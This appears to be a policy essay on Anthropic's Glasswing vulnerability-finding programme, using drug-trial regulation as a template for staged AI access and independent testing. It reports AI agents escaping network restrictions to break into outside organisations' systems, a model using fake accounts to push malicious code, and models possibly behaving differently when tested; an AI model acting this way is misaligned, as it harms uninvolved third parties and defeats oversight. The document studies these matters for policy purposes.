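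Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group because most of them publish no flaws in a typical month, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, supply more than two fifths of the group's total. Access very probably led the partners to publish more flaws, but the size of the estimated increase depends heavily on the comparison group. The partners also have some of the best-staffed security teams in the world, so a hospital or water company with the same model would probably achieve much less.

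### What attackers did

To see whether the extra disclosures had helped attackers, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the US government and one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

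The number of exploited flaws did not change in Mosk's comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms, so the lower share does not mean that attacks fell by two thirds. Both before and after the launch, the 13 partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If firms then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6% without any drop in attacks.

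The share of flaws that attackers were already using at the time of publication fell by about 70%, for much the same reason. Companies often discover such flaws by noticing an attack. Flaws found by scanning code are, almost by definition, not discovered that way, so adding thousands of them automatically lowers the share.

The fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. Compared with Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant over one month but not over three, while compared with the 26 other firms, it is significant over three months but not over one. Exploitation is so rare that in the main study period attackers exploited only eight flaws at Chinese firms within three months, compared with 59 at the partners.

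The data do support the narrower conclusion that attackers were not using the extra flaws. Partners may have removed them before attackers could find them, or attackers might never have found them anyway. If the first explanation is right, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall. Six months is too soon to expect that, because attackers had probably prepared most of that period's exploits before the launch. The counts are also small enough to hide a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though not a doubling.

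A widely used scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, in step with disclosures. Attackers may have had more flaws to choose from than they had time to exploit, and better AI models would let them exploit more.

### Where outside researchers went

Glasswing gave the partners' security teams a tool that independent bug bounty researchers could not get. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no more likely to stop working.

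These percentages describe small numbers. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on partners' products, the drop amounts to about one flaw every two years. Their output on those products had also been drifting down during 2025, so part of the decline might have happened anyway. If the shift is real, companies outside the programme gained a little, because skilled people moved to code the model had not searched.

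### Why the published counts differ so much

Glasswing's best-known results are counts of software flaws, which are much simpler than Mosk's estimates and range from 217 to nearly 38,000. The counts cover different software and different stages between suspecting a flaw and fixing it.

The most concrete figure comes from Mozilla, which announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). A similar search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the model rather than from a bigger effort, because the Firefox team had been working around the clock since February. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models with helping.

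The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. If so, the model's advantage was speed and volume. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders could now find every flaw. That was premature, since the later attacks on Firefox by Ament and colleagues relied partly on an unpublished flaw.

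The partners' count is much larger and much less certain. In May Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. It did not say how many they had fixed, and most were still secret, so outsiders could not check them. Little of this work reaches the public catalogue. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but in Mosk's data it published no flaws in April or May and about one a month over the summer. A company that runs software on its own servers can often fix it without customers installing anything, so many such bugs never need an identifier.

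Anthropic has also been scanning open-source software itself, separately from its partners' work, and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The totals on 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers answered | 3,635 |
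| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The first row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or theory about a flaw that the model produced, before anyone had checked it. The often-quoted accuracy rate of 94.2% applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the security firms reviewed. It also counts flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. More than 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

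### The VulnCheck review

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the firm's researcher Patrick Garrity, gave a far harsher assessment. Garrity used the dashboard's ledger, which lists individual findings but hides their details until their disclosure period ends. Only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. The rest were duplicates, withdrawn or not yet reported.

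Some of this criticism rests on how Anthropic labels its data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the review with the dashboard, points out that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws where VulnCheck counts 217. Anthropic's count includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

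VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that Anthropic itself had listed twice, so the jump points to poor sorting by Anthropic. VulnCheck had taken it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, which was a nuisance for them.

Other parts of the criticism are better supported. As of September, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. This gap is a reason to treat the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws with caution, although nobody has published a similar check of that count. The results for curl were worse. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that Daniel Stenberg had made public by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine had yet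 to be assessed.

VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity saw this as evidence that the original warnings were exaggerated. But the low number of exploited flaws is ambiguous in the same way as Mosk's results, because maintainers also prevent a flaw from being exploited when they fix it early.

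Everyone doing the counting has something to sell or promote. Anthropic sells the model, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding project of his own. More importantly, the ledger covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic found. It omits what Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products, so a poor record in the ledger and a good one in Mosk's study can both be accurate.

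### Whether fixing is now the bottleneck

Anthropic has argued since May that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and that progress now depends on verifying, disclosing and patching them. Its own figures for open-source software support this, and the first constraint is verification. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

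The service Anthropic launched with that post lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. This relieves Anthropic's reviewers by passing the work to volunteers, who often have even less time. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since late October because so many were arriving.

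Patching is the next constraint. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws by November, partly because many of the reports were new. More than half of those awaiting a fix had entered the ledger since early September. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that have been patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

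Organisations that repair their own code have been much quicker. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for a single release. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a far larger total for Anthropic's own systems. These organisations have paid staff to make repairs and don't need anyone else's permission, whereas an open-source project may depend on one volunteer working in their spare time.

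It is less clear whether repairs are holding back the Glasswing partners. Mosk studied 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to vendors. Partners fixed theirs about as fast as before, relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes for partners' flaws as quickly as before.

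These tests count only flaws that firms have fixed and published, so they would miss any backlog. The vendor test also covers only flaws reported through June, before most of the summer surge. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, the firms would take about 21 months to publish 10,000 findings. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and many will never need a public entry. Still, it suggests that partners were finding flaws faster than they were dealing with them, as Mosk suspects.

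If so, giving the same companies a better model would mostly lengthen their lists of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them. Faster patching, which mattered most in Landolt and colleagues' game, would do more good. Users then have to install the updates, and neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's dashboard includes evidence on whether they do.

Anthropic nevertheless plans to shorten its usual 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter deadline for repairs makes sense if attackers with comparable models will soon find the same flaws. It will be hardest to meet for the volunteer maintainers who have already asked for more time.

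## Clinical trials as a template

Anthropic quadrupled the size of Project Glasswing on a schedule it set itself. A drug company cannot expand access to an unapproved drug that way. It needs permission to begin trials, starts with a few dozen people, and cannot sell the drug until a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has examined the results. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*. The comparison is useful for accidents, in which a model does damage that nobody wanted, but it works badly for deliberate misuse, which was the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

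### How an unapproved drug reaches people

A company that wants to test a new drug in people applies to the FDA with its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial, if the risk to participants is unreasonable, the researchers are unqualified or the company has supplied too little information. The agency can order a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. An ethics committee also reviews the plan, and participants give informed consent after hearing about the trial's purpose and risks.

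Trials usually run in three phases. The participant numbers in the table come from eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. The durations and failure rates come from Levi's *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (1991) and are for American trials of the time.

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Duration | Share of drugs that fail here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Which doses are safe? | Six months to a year | 29% |
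| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does the drug work against the disease? | Up to two years | 39% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | One to three years | 3 to 5% |

A trial's plan can include stopping rules, which state in advance what results would end the trial early. Researchers who keep checking their results will eventually see a pattern due to chance. If a drug does nothing and they test for an effect at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data, they have about a 14% chance of finding a false effect at least once. Stopping rules therefore usually require stronger evidence for ending a trial early than for drawing a conclusion at the end.

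Many large trials have a data monitoring committee. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes it as a group of experts, appointed by the company, who review the results as they come in and advise whether the trial is still safe and worth continuing. Outsiders do this because the people who designed a trial may not judge it objectively. According to the law firm King & Spalding (2024), the committee is generally the only group that knows during the trial how patients on the drug are doing compared with the rest. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, consider this confidentiality essential to a trial's credibility. If doctors heard that the new drug was slightly ahead, they might stop putting patients in the other group before anyone knew whether the lead was real. But the committee can only advise, and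 the FDA does not recommend one for most trials.

After phase 3, the company applies to sell the drug, and the FDA reviews all the evidence. Monitoring continues after approval because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. The FDA can require further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug. Companies often neglect the further studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on the drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

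### TGN1412 and the case for waiting

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated immune cells, and its maker, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave it to six healthy men. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in monkeys (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Within minutes, the men's immune systems began releasing large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, and all six went into intensive care with several organs failing. Some were permanently injured (*Living in LALA land?*).

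The researchers had relied on the tiny dose for safety and did not leave enough time between volunteers. The first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received his infusion. If the team had treated one man and waited until the next day, the other five would have escaped harm. Researchers now usually stagger the first doses of a risky new drug, treating one volunteer and watching for a reaction before they treat the next.

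How long to wait depends on how quickly the harm appears. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused no sign of liver damage in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers took everyone off the drug, but seven more patients fell ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

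An AI developer could stagger access in the same way, by admitting a few partners and pausing before admitting more. Google launched its Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners, which left little room to stagger access. A short pause would be long enough to discover that a model deletes its users' files, since they would notice within days, but not that a partner's employee had copied an exploit and kept it for six months. Waiting long enough to rule that out could use up the whole head start, because open-weight models catch up in roughly the same time.

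### Expanded access and the parallel track

Some patients will die before a trial ends. Expanded access lets them use an unapproved drug outside a trial, under the conditions in FDA's *Expanded Access*. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition, no comparable treatment and no way of joining a trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

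A licensed physician supervises the treatment and reports any side effects. Informed consent and ethics review still apply. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the physician then has 15 working days to send the paperwork. Permission normally covers a single course of treatment, after which the FDA receives a written summary of the results.

The FDA allowed such treatment only informally until 1987, according to the Federal Register (2009). AIDS activists found the first formal route too narrow because the agency wanted almost as much evidence as it did for full approval. Larry Kramer, who founded the campaign group ACT UP, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the average study took seven to ten years, while people lived an average of two years after an AIDS diagnosis. ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and *AIDS Activists Pave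 the Way* (Highleyman, 2021) credits the protest with helping to change the rules.

ACT UP had also presented a detailed plan to government researchers that April. Under this "parallel track", people who could not join a trial and had no reasonable alternative would get a drug as soon as phase 2 began. Many scientists feared that trials would lose their participants, because patients who could get the drug outside a study would have little reason to join one and risk being in the group that went without it.

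Anthony Fauci, who led the government's main AIDS research institute, shared that fear at first. The activists persuaded him that the trials would be safe if the parallel track took only people who could not join them. It might also improve the trials, because some patients had joined only to get a drug and were not following the instructions. Fauci endorsed the idea in June 1989 without warning the FDA, which had the legal power to decide. That September the government approved wide use of ddI, a drug for people whom the standard treatment, AZT, had failed or made ill. The manufacturer said it might refuse patients who qualified for its trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*.

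One of the activists later had doubts about what they had won. In *Access Versus Answers*, Harrington (1996) wrote that 16,000 people took ddI through the parallel track, and that a much larger trial would have shown in six months instead of three years whether it worked. The outcome was worse with ddC, another AIDS drug, because its maker, Roche, promised follow-up studies in return for early approval and never carried them out. Early access can produce good evidence if someone designs it to do so, as happened with a third drug, d4T. Its manufacturer gave it to 27,000 patients before approval, compared two doses, and found that the lower one was safer.

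### Six premises

Drug trials rest on six premises that are usually true of drugs. They hold to different degrees for early access to an AI model.

| Premise | Deliberate misuse | Accidents and unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Participants bear the risk and consent to it | Fails | Partly holds |
| Participants resemble later users | Fails | Mostly holds |
| A control group can reveal the harm | Fails | Holds if the harm is common enough |
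| Nobody is trying to cause the harm | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Use can stop | Partly holds | Mostly holds for hosted models |
| An independent body decides on release | Not so far | Not so far |

### Who bears the risk

A trial participant takes the drug and suffers any side effects. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on trials, notes that drug development has little or no history of harming anyone else. Informed consent and ethics review protect participants because they carry the risk.

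A partner with early access to a model like Mythos Preview bears much less of the risk than a participant in a clinical trial does. If one of the partner's employees uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, though they never agreed to the risk. The partner also gains so much from access that organisations compete for it. An ethics committee would therefore have to protect outsiders rather than partners. Outsiders cannot consent for themselves because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

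The risk from accidents is more evenly spread. If a company's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) deletes the company's own files, the company bears the loss, and it accepted that risk when it signed the contract. But agents can also reach other people's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not agreed to take part in the training or testing.

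### Why a quiet preview says little about misuse

Trials predict a drug's effects on the public because the participants resemble the people who will later take it. The partners in a defensive programme resemble later defenders but are very unlike later attackers. The developer has checked who they are, rejected applicants it distrusted and monitored those it accepted. If nobody misuses the model during the preview, that may be because of the vetting, which ends at general release.

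The numbers are also too small. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance, *p*, of misusing the model, and that none of them does. The largest *p* that is reasonably consistent with this clean record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if none of a restricted model's 5,000 users misused it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. If 10 million people then received the model, as many as 6,000 of them could misuse it. This estimate assumes that the 5,000 were a random sample of the public, but the developer chose them for their trustworthiness, so the public's rate could be higher.

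A better way to measure misuse is to ask people to attempt it. The nearest medical equivalent is a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a disease. According to the physician's essay, a developer would need about 3,000 groups, each with a budget of $1 million, to try and fail before it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such groups could get a dangerous ability out of a model. That would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a phase 3 trial. Testing with amateurs is far cheaper. People played more than a million sessions of Gandalf, an online game in which they tried to trick an AI system into breaking its rules.

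Even a good result would not last, because attackers learn from one another, and a model that resisted every known trick in June may be vulnerable to a new one in September. A drug does not become more poisonous when people read about its trial. The essay therefore concludes that AI companies can learn a great deal from drug development about side effects, but must look elsewhere for ways to prevent abuse.

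A control group would not help much either. Researchers normally compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not. If someone at a partner organisation used a model to attack companies at random, the attacks would harm companies with and without access equally, so comparing the two groups would show no difference.

Researchers also have to know which harm to look for. Drug regulators, for example, can use decades of data to estimate the risk of liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risk of the worst harms from AI, some of which nobody may have imagined. They point to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

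### What a preview can show about accidents

A developer can learn far more about accidents from the same 5,000 people, because every task is a chance for something to go wrong. If each person gave the model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, that would be 3 million tasks. If none caused a serious accident, the rule of three would put the serious accident rate below about one in a million tasks. The actual bound would be looser, because similar tasks tend to fail in similar ways. But partners do much the same work as later customers, and few want to hide that a model has damaged their systems.

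An accident can go unnoticed even when there are records of it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A small group of testers could easily miss something that rare. Months of use by partners would be more likely to reveal it, but only if someone examines the records. That is harder when a partner is exempt from data retention.

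If more organisations qualify than a developer can admit at once, it could also draw lots to decide who goes first and use those still waiting as a control group. Mosk had to compare Glasswing's partners mainly with Chinese firms, because Anthropic had not chosen the partners at random. A lottery would have given clearer evidence about both the benefits and the accidents. It would be irresponsible to make the maker of a major operating system wait because of a bad draw, so the lottery should be among applicants of similar importance.

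Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests but not in real use. This is an argument for previews, because partners use the model for real work, which gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

Preview partners also have to use the same product that the public will get. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview without the classifiers that the public got with Fable 5, so their experience provided little evidence of how often those classifiers would miss an attack or block harmless work. A drug company that changed its product after the trials would have to show that the old results still applied.

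### Stopping a model

If the FDA terminates permission for a trial, the company must stop giving people the drug and recall its unused stock. A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster, by closing the accounts. Withdrawal deals with most accidents, because a model that nobody can use does no further damage. It is less effective against misuse, because a partner keeps any exploits it has already written, much as the drug fialuridine went on harming patients who had stopped taking it.

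Stopping early access also harms defenders more than attackers. When the US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, security teams lost a tool, while attackers kept whatever other models they were using. A developer should therefore be able to suspend one partner or one ability without shutting down the whole programme.

### An FDA for AI

In the drug system, a regulator decides whether a product is safe enough to sell, rather than the company that makes it. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires tests before release and bases its decision on the results. These two powers reinforce each other. Companies test thoroughly because they need approval, and they behave well with one drug because they will want approval for the next.

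The United States built this system slowly, usually after a disaster. The first national drug law, in 1906, required no approval. In 1937 a medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed 107 people, and from 1938 companies had to prove that a drug was safe. After thalidomide injured babies overseas, a 1962 law also required companies to prove that a drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a sign that AI regulation could develop gradually too, but they admit that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

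They also explain why the drug system is hard to copy. A drug's molecule stays the same, but anyone with a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it further. The developer may also offer the model in several forms. A regulator would have had to decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, needed one approval or two. Anthropic then released two more versions of each by November. According to Levi, the FDA had 180 days to rule on an application, longer than Anthropic took to get from the first version to the third.

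A check just before release may also come too late, because a thief could steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold. An American approval rule also would not have stopped Z.ai, a foreign developer, from publishing GLM-5.3. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible, but they see the two greatest obstacles as enforcing the rules and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk.

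Measurement has improved since Carpenter and Ezell wrote. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now compare models' hacking skills on common tests. In June 2026 an executive order provided for an official benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity. Just Security argued that this benchmark was the foundation a mandatory system would need, although the order rejected mandatory approval. President Trump had cancelled an earlier draft, also voluntary for developers, an hour before he was due to sign it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* concluded that Hassett's comparison with the FDA had collapsed. That is correct under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a regulator that cannot refuse approval is only collecting information.

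*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a regulator that could approve or reject a release, or ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing it.

Opponents of approval doubt that a government would use the power well. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that AI models are not drugs and that their risks are too hard to assess. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could hold back the entire economy, and that large companies could survive the approval process but start-ups could not. Delaying a product like Fable would indeed hold back the many kinds of work people use it for. Delay is a weaker objection to an approval rule that covers only exploit writing, a capability Anthropic already withholds from the public.

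The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an approval agency would punish companies that were out of political favour. It also pointed out that the White House had promised a voluntary system and then invoked export controls when Anthropic widened access to Fable and Mythos. The episode supports Cato's concern, but it also shows that the government can block a model without an approval law and with fewer constraints than the FDA faces. The FDA must give written reasons for a clinical hold and reconsider it if the company asks.

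### What early access could borrow

A developer could adopt parts of the trial system without waiting for a regulator, for example by publishing the criteria for expanding a programme before it begins. Each phase of a trial tests something the next phase depends on. Glasswing could sensibly have tested first whether partners could fix flaws as fast as they found them, since Mosk's data suggest that they could not. Anthropic might have required the first 50 partners to fix half of their serious findings before it admitted another 150. However, the organisations that joined in June already had only a short head start, and a strict condition could have left them with none. A time limit on each stage would reduce that risk.

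Stopping rules would name an event, a response and the person responsible. For example, if an outsider gets into a partner's account, the developer could suspend that partner the same day and admit nobody else until it knows how the breach happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. They also want evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with preset stopping criteria for AI features in clinical and research software, where a full randomised trial may not be feasible.

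A small monitoring committee could apply those rules. It should come from outside because a developer that earns money from access has a reason to keep expanding it. Partners do not want their rivals to see their security failures, so the committee could read every partner's incident reports in confidence and tell the developer only to continue, widen or pause access. It might notice that three partners had reported the same odd behaviour, a pattern no single partner could see. The developer could ignore the advice, as a drug company can, but publishing the recommendation afterwards would make that embarrassing. Interim trial results sometimes leak, so the reports should be summaries that leave out the details of unrepaired flaws.

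Registration would let outsiders check whether a developer had kept to its plan. Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the US public register of trials. Organisations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. Hill suggests small pilots and simulations where a full trial would take too long. High-risk systems would also have to meet preset safety thresholds, though Hill does not say who would set them.

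A simpler register could start with early access programmes. Each entry would give the start date, the number and type of partners, the abilities they can use, the criteria for widening or stopping access, and the date by which the developer will report results. Developers could not then hide a programme that went badly. The register should not have to name every partner, because a list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool would help attackers choose their targets. Similarly, the FDA does not reveal that a company has applied to test a drug unless this is already public.

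Finally, early access needs a route for urgent cases. Suppose criminals are attacking a hospital through a flaw in its software, and the public version of a model refuses to analyse their exploit. Anthropic's quickest security tier takes about two days to approve an applicant, but an attack can do its damage in hours. The conditions for expanded access adapt well to this situation. The hospital faces a serious and immediate threat, no public tool is good enough, and it has no time for the normal application. The developer could approve access by telephone, for that incident only, and collect the paperwork later.

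The main difference is again who bears the risk. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug mostly endangers himself, whereas a criminal who faked an emergency could obtain a tool for attacking others. To guard against this, a security company that the developer has already vetted could take the physician's role and operate the model on the hospital's behalf.

The developer should also record what happened each time, to avoid repeating the mistake Harrington saw with the drug ddI, which thousands of people took but doctors learned little from. Several similar emergencies would suggest that the ordinary rules exclude people who need access. When the FDA receives many requests for the same drug and purpose, it can ask the company to replace them with a single programme for the whole group.

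## Early access for independent testers

Independent testers have to tell outsiders whether a developer's claims about its model are true, whereas a security team with early access only needs the model to help it repair software. Testers therefore need enough time, deeper access than other partners get, and freedom to publish their findings. Their access should resemble that of a data monitoring committee, which can advise stopping a drug trial because it sees results that hardly anyone else does. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let testers work inside their offices, though both kept some control over what the testers could publish.

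### Time, unrestricted models and internal records

Outside testers often used to get a finished model shortly before its release. If they have a week and find something alarming on the sixth day, the developer must either postpone the launch or ignore them. Testing earlier versions gives both sides more time to act on problems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as launch candidates. Recent projects have also lasted much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

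Testers also need versions of the model without safeguards. If a classifier blocks every dangerous request, testers are measuring the classifier and learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the classifier or stole the weights. Security tests therefore normally run with the public safeguards off.

Such tests can themselves cause harm. When Britain's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, it deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default.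 The four earlier break-ins by Claude models all happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had put the models online (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A tester with an unrestricted model needs to contain it at least as carefully as a security firm protects its account.

Some risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Testers can't learn by questioning a model whether the developer monitors every place where its staff use it, or how they respond to alarms. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A bank or browser maker using the model to find flaws would not need this information.

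### Who pays the tester

A tester's independence depends on who pays, who picks the questions, who can block or redact the report, and who can end the access. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a charity may test a model for free, but its work is of little use to the public if the company can suppress the results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. It can afford this because of large donations. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is also unpaid for its project at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides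 devices and a workspace.

Testers can depend on developers through personal ties as well as money. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because of such ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The objection is fair, but few people know how to test these models and most of them know one another, so a strict rule against such ties would also exclude much of the expertise. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are a more practical remedy.

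Operational independence is even harder to achieve. The six METR employees who now work at Anthropic use its equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement protects secrets, but it also means METR needs Anthropic's daily cooperation to do its job.

### Who picks the questions

Anthropic calls METR's access "employee-like". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that embedded testers would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised employee-like access too. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, are narrower than the remit Amodei described, because they give each of four organisations a particular subject.

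| Tester at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | The first phase covers only that run |
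| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Signals inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Within these subjects the testers have some freedom. METR can set its own priorities and devise its own experiments on the chosen run. Transluce can use some of its own tests and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves which Transluce employees take part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access, and that Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

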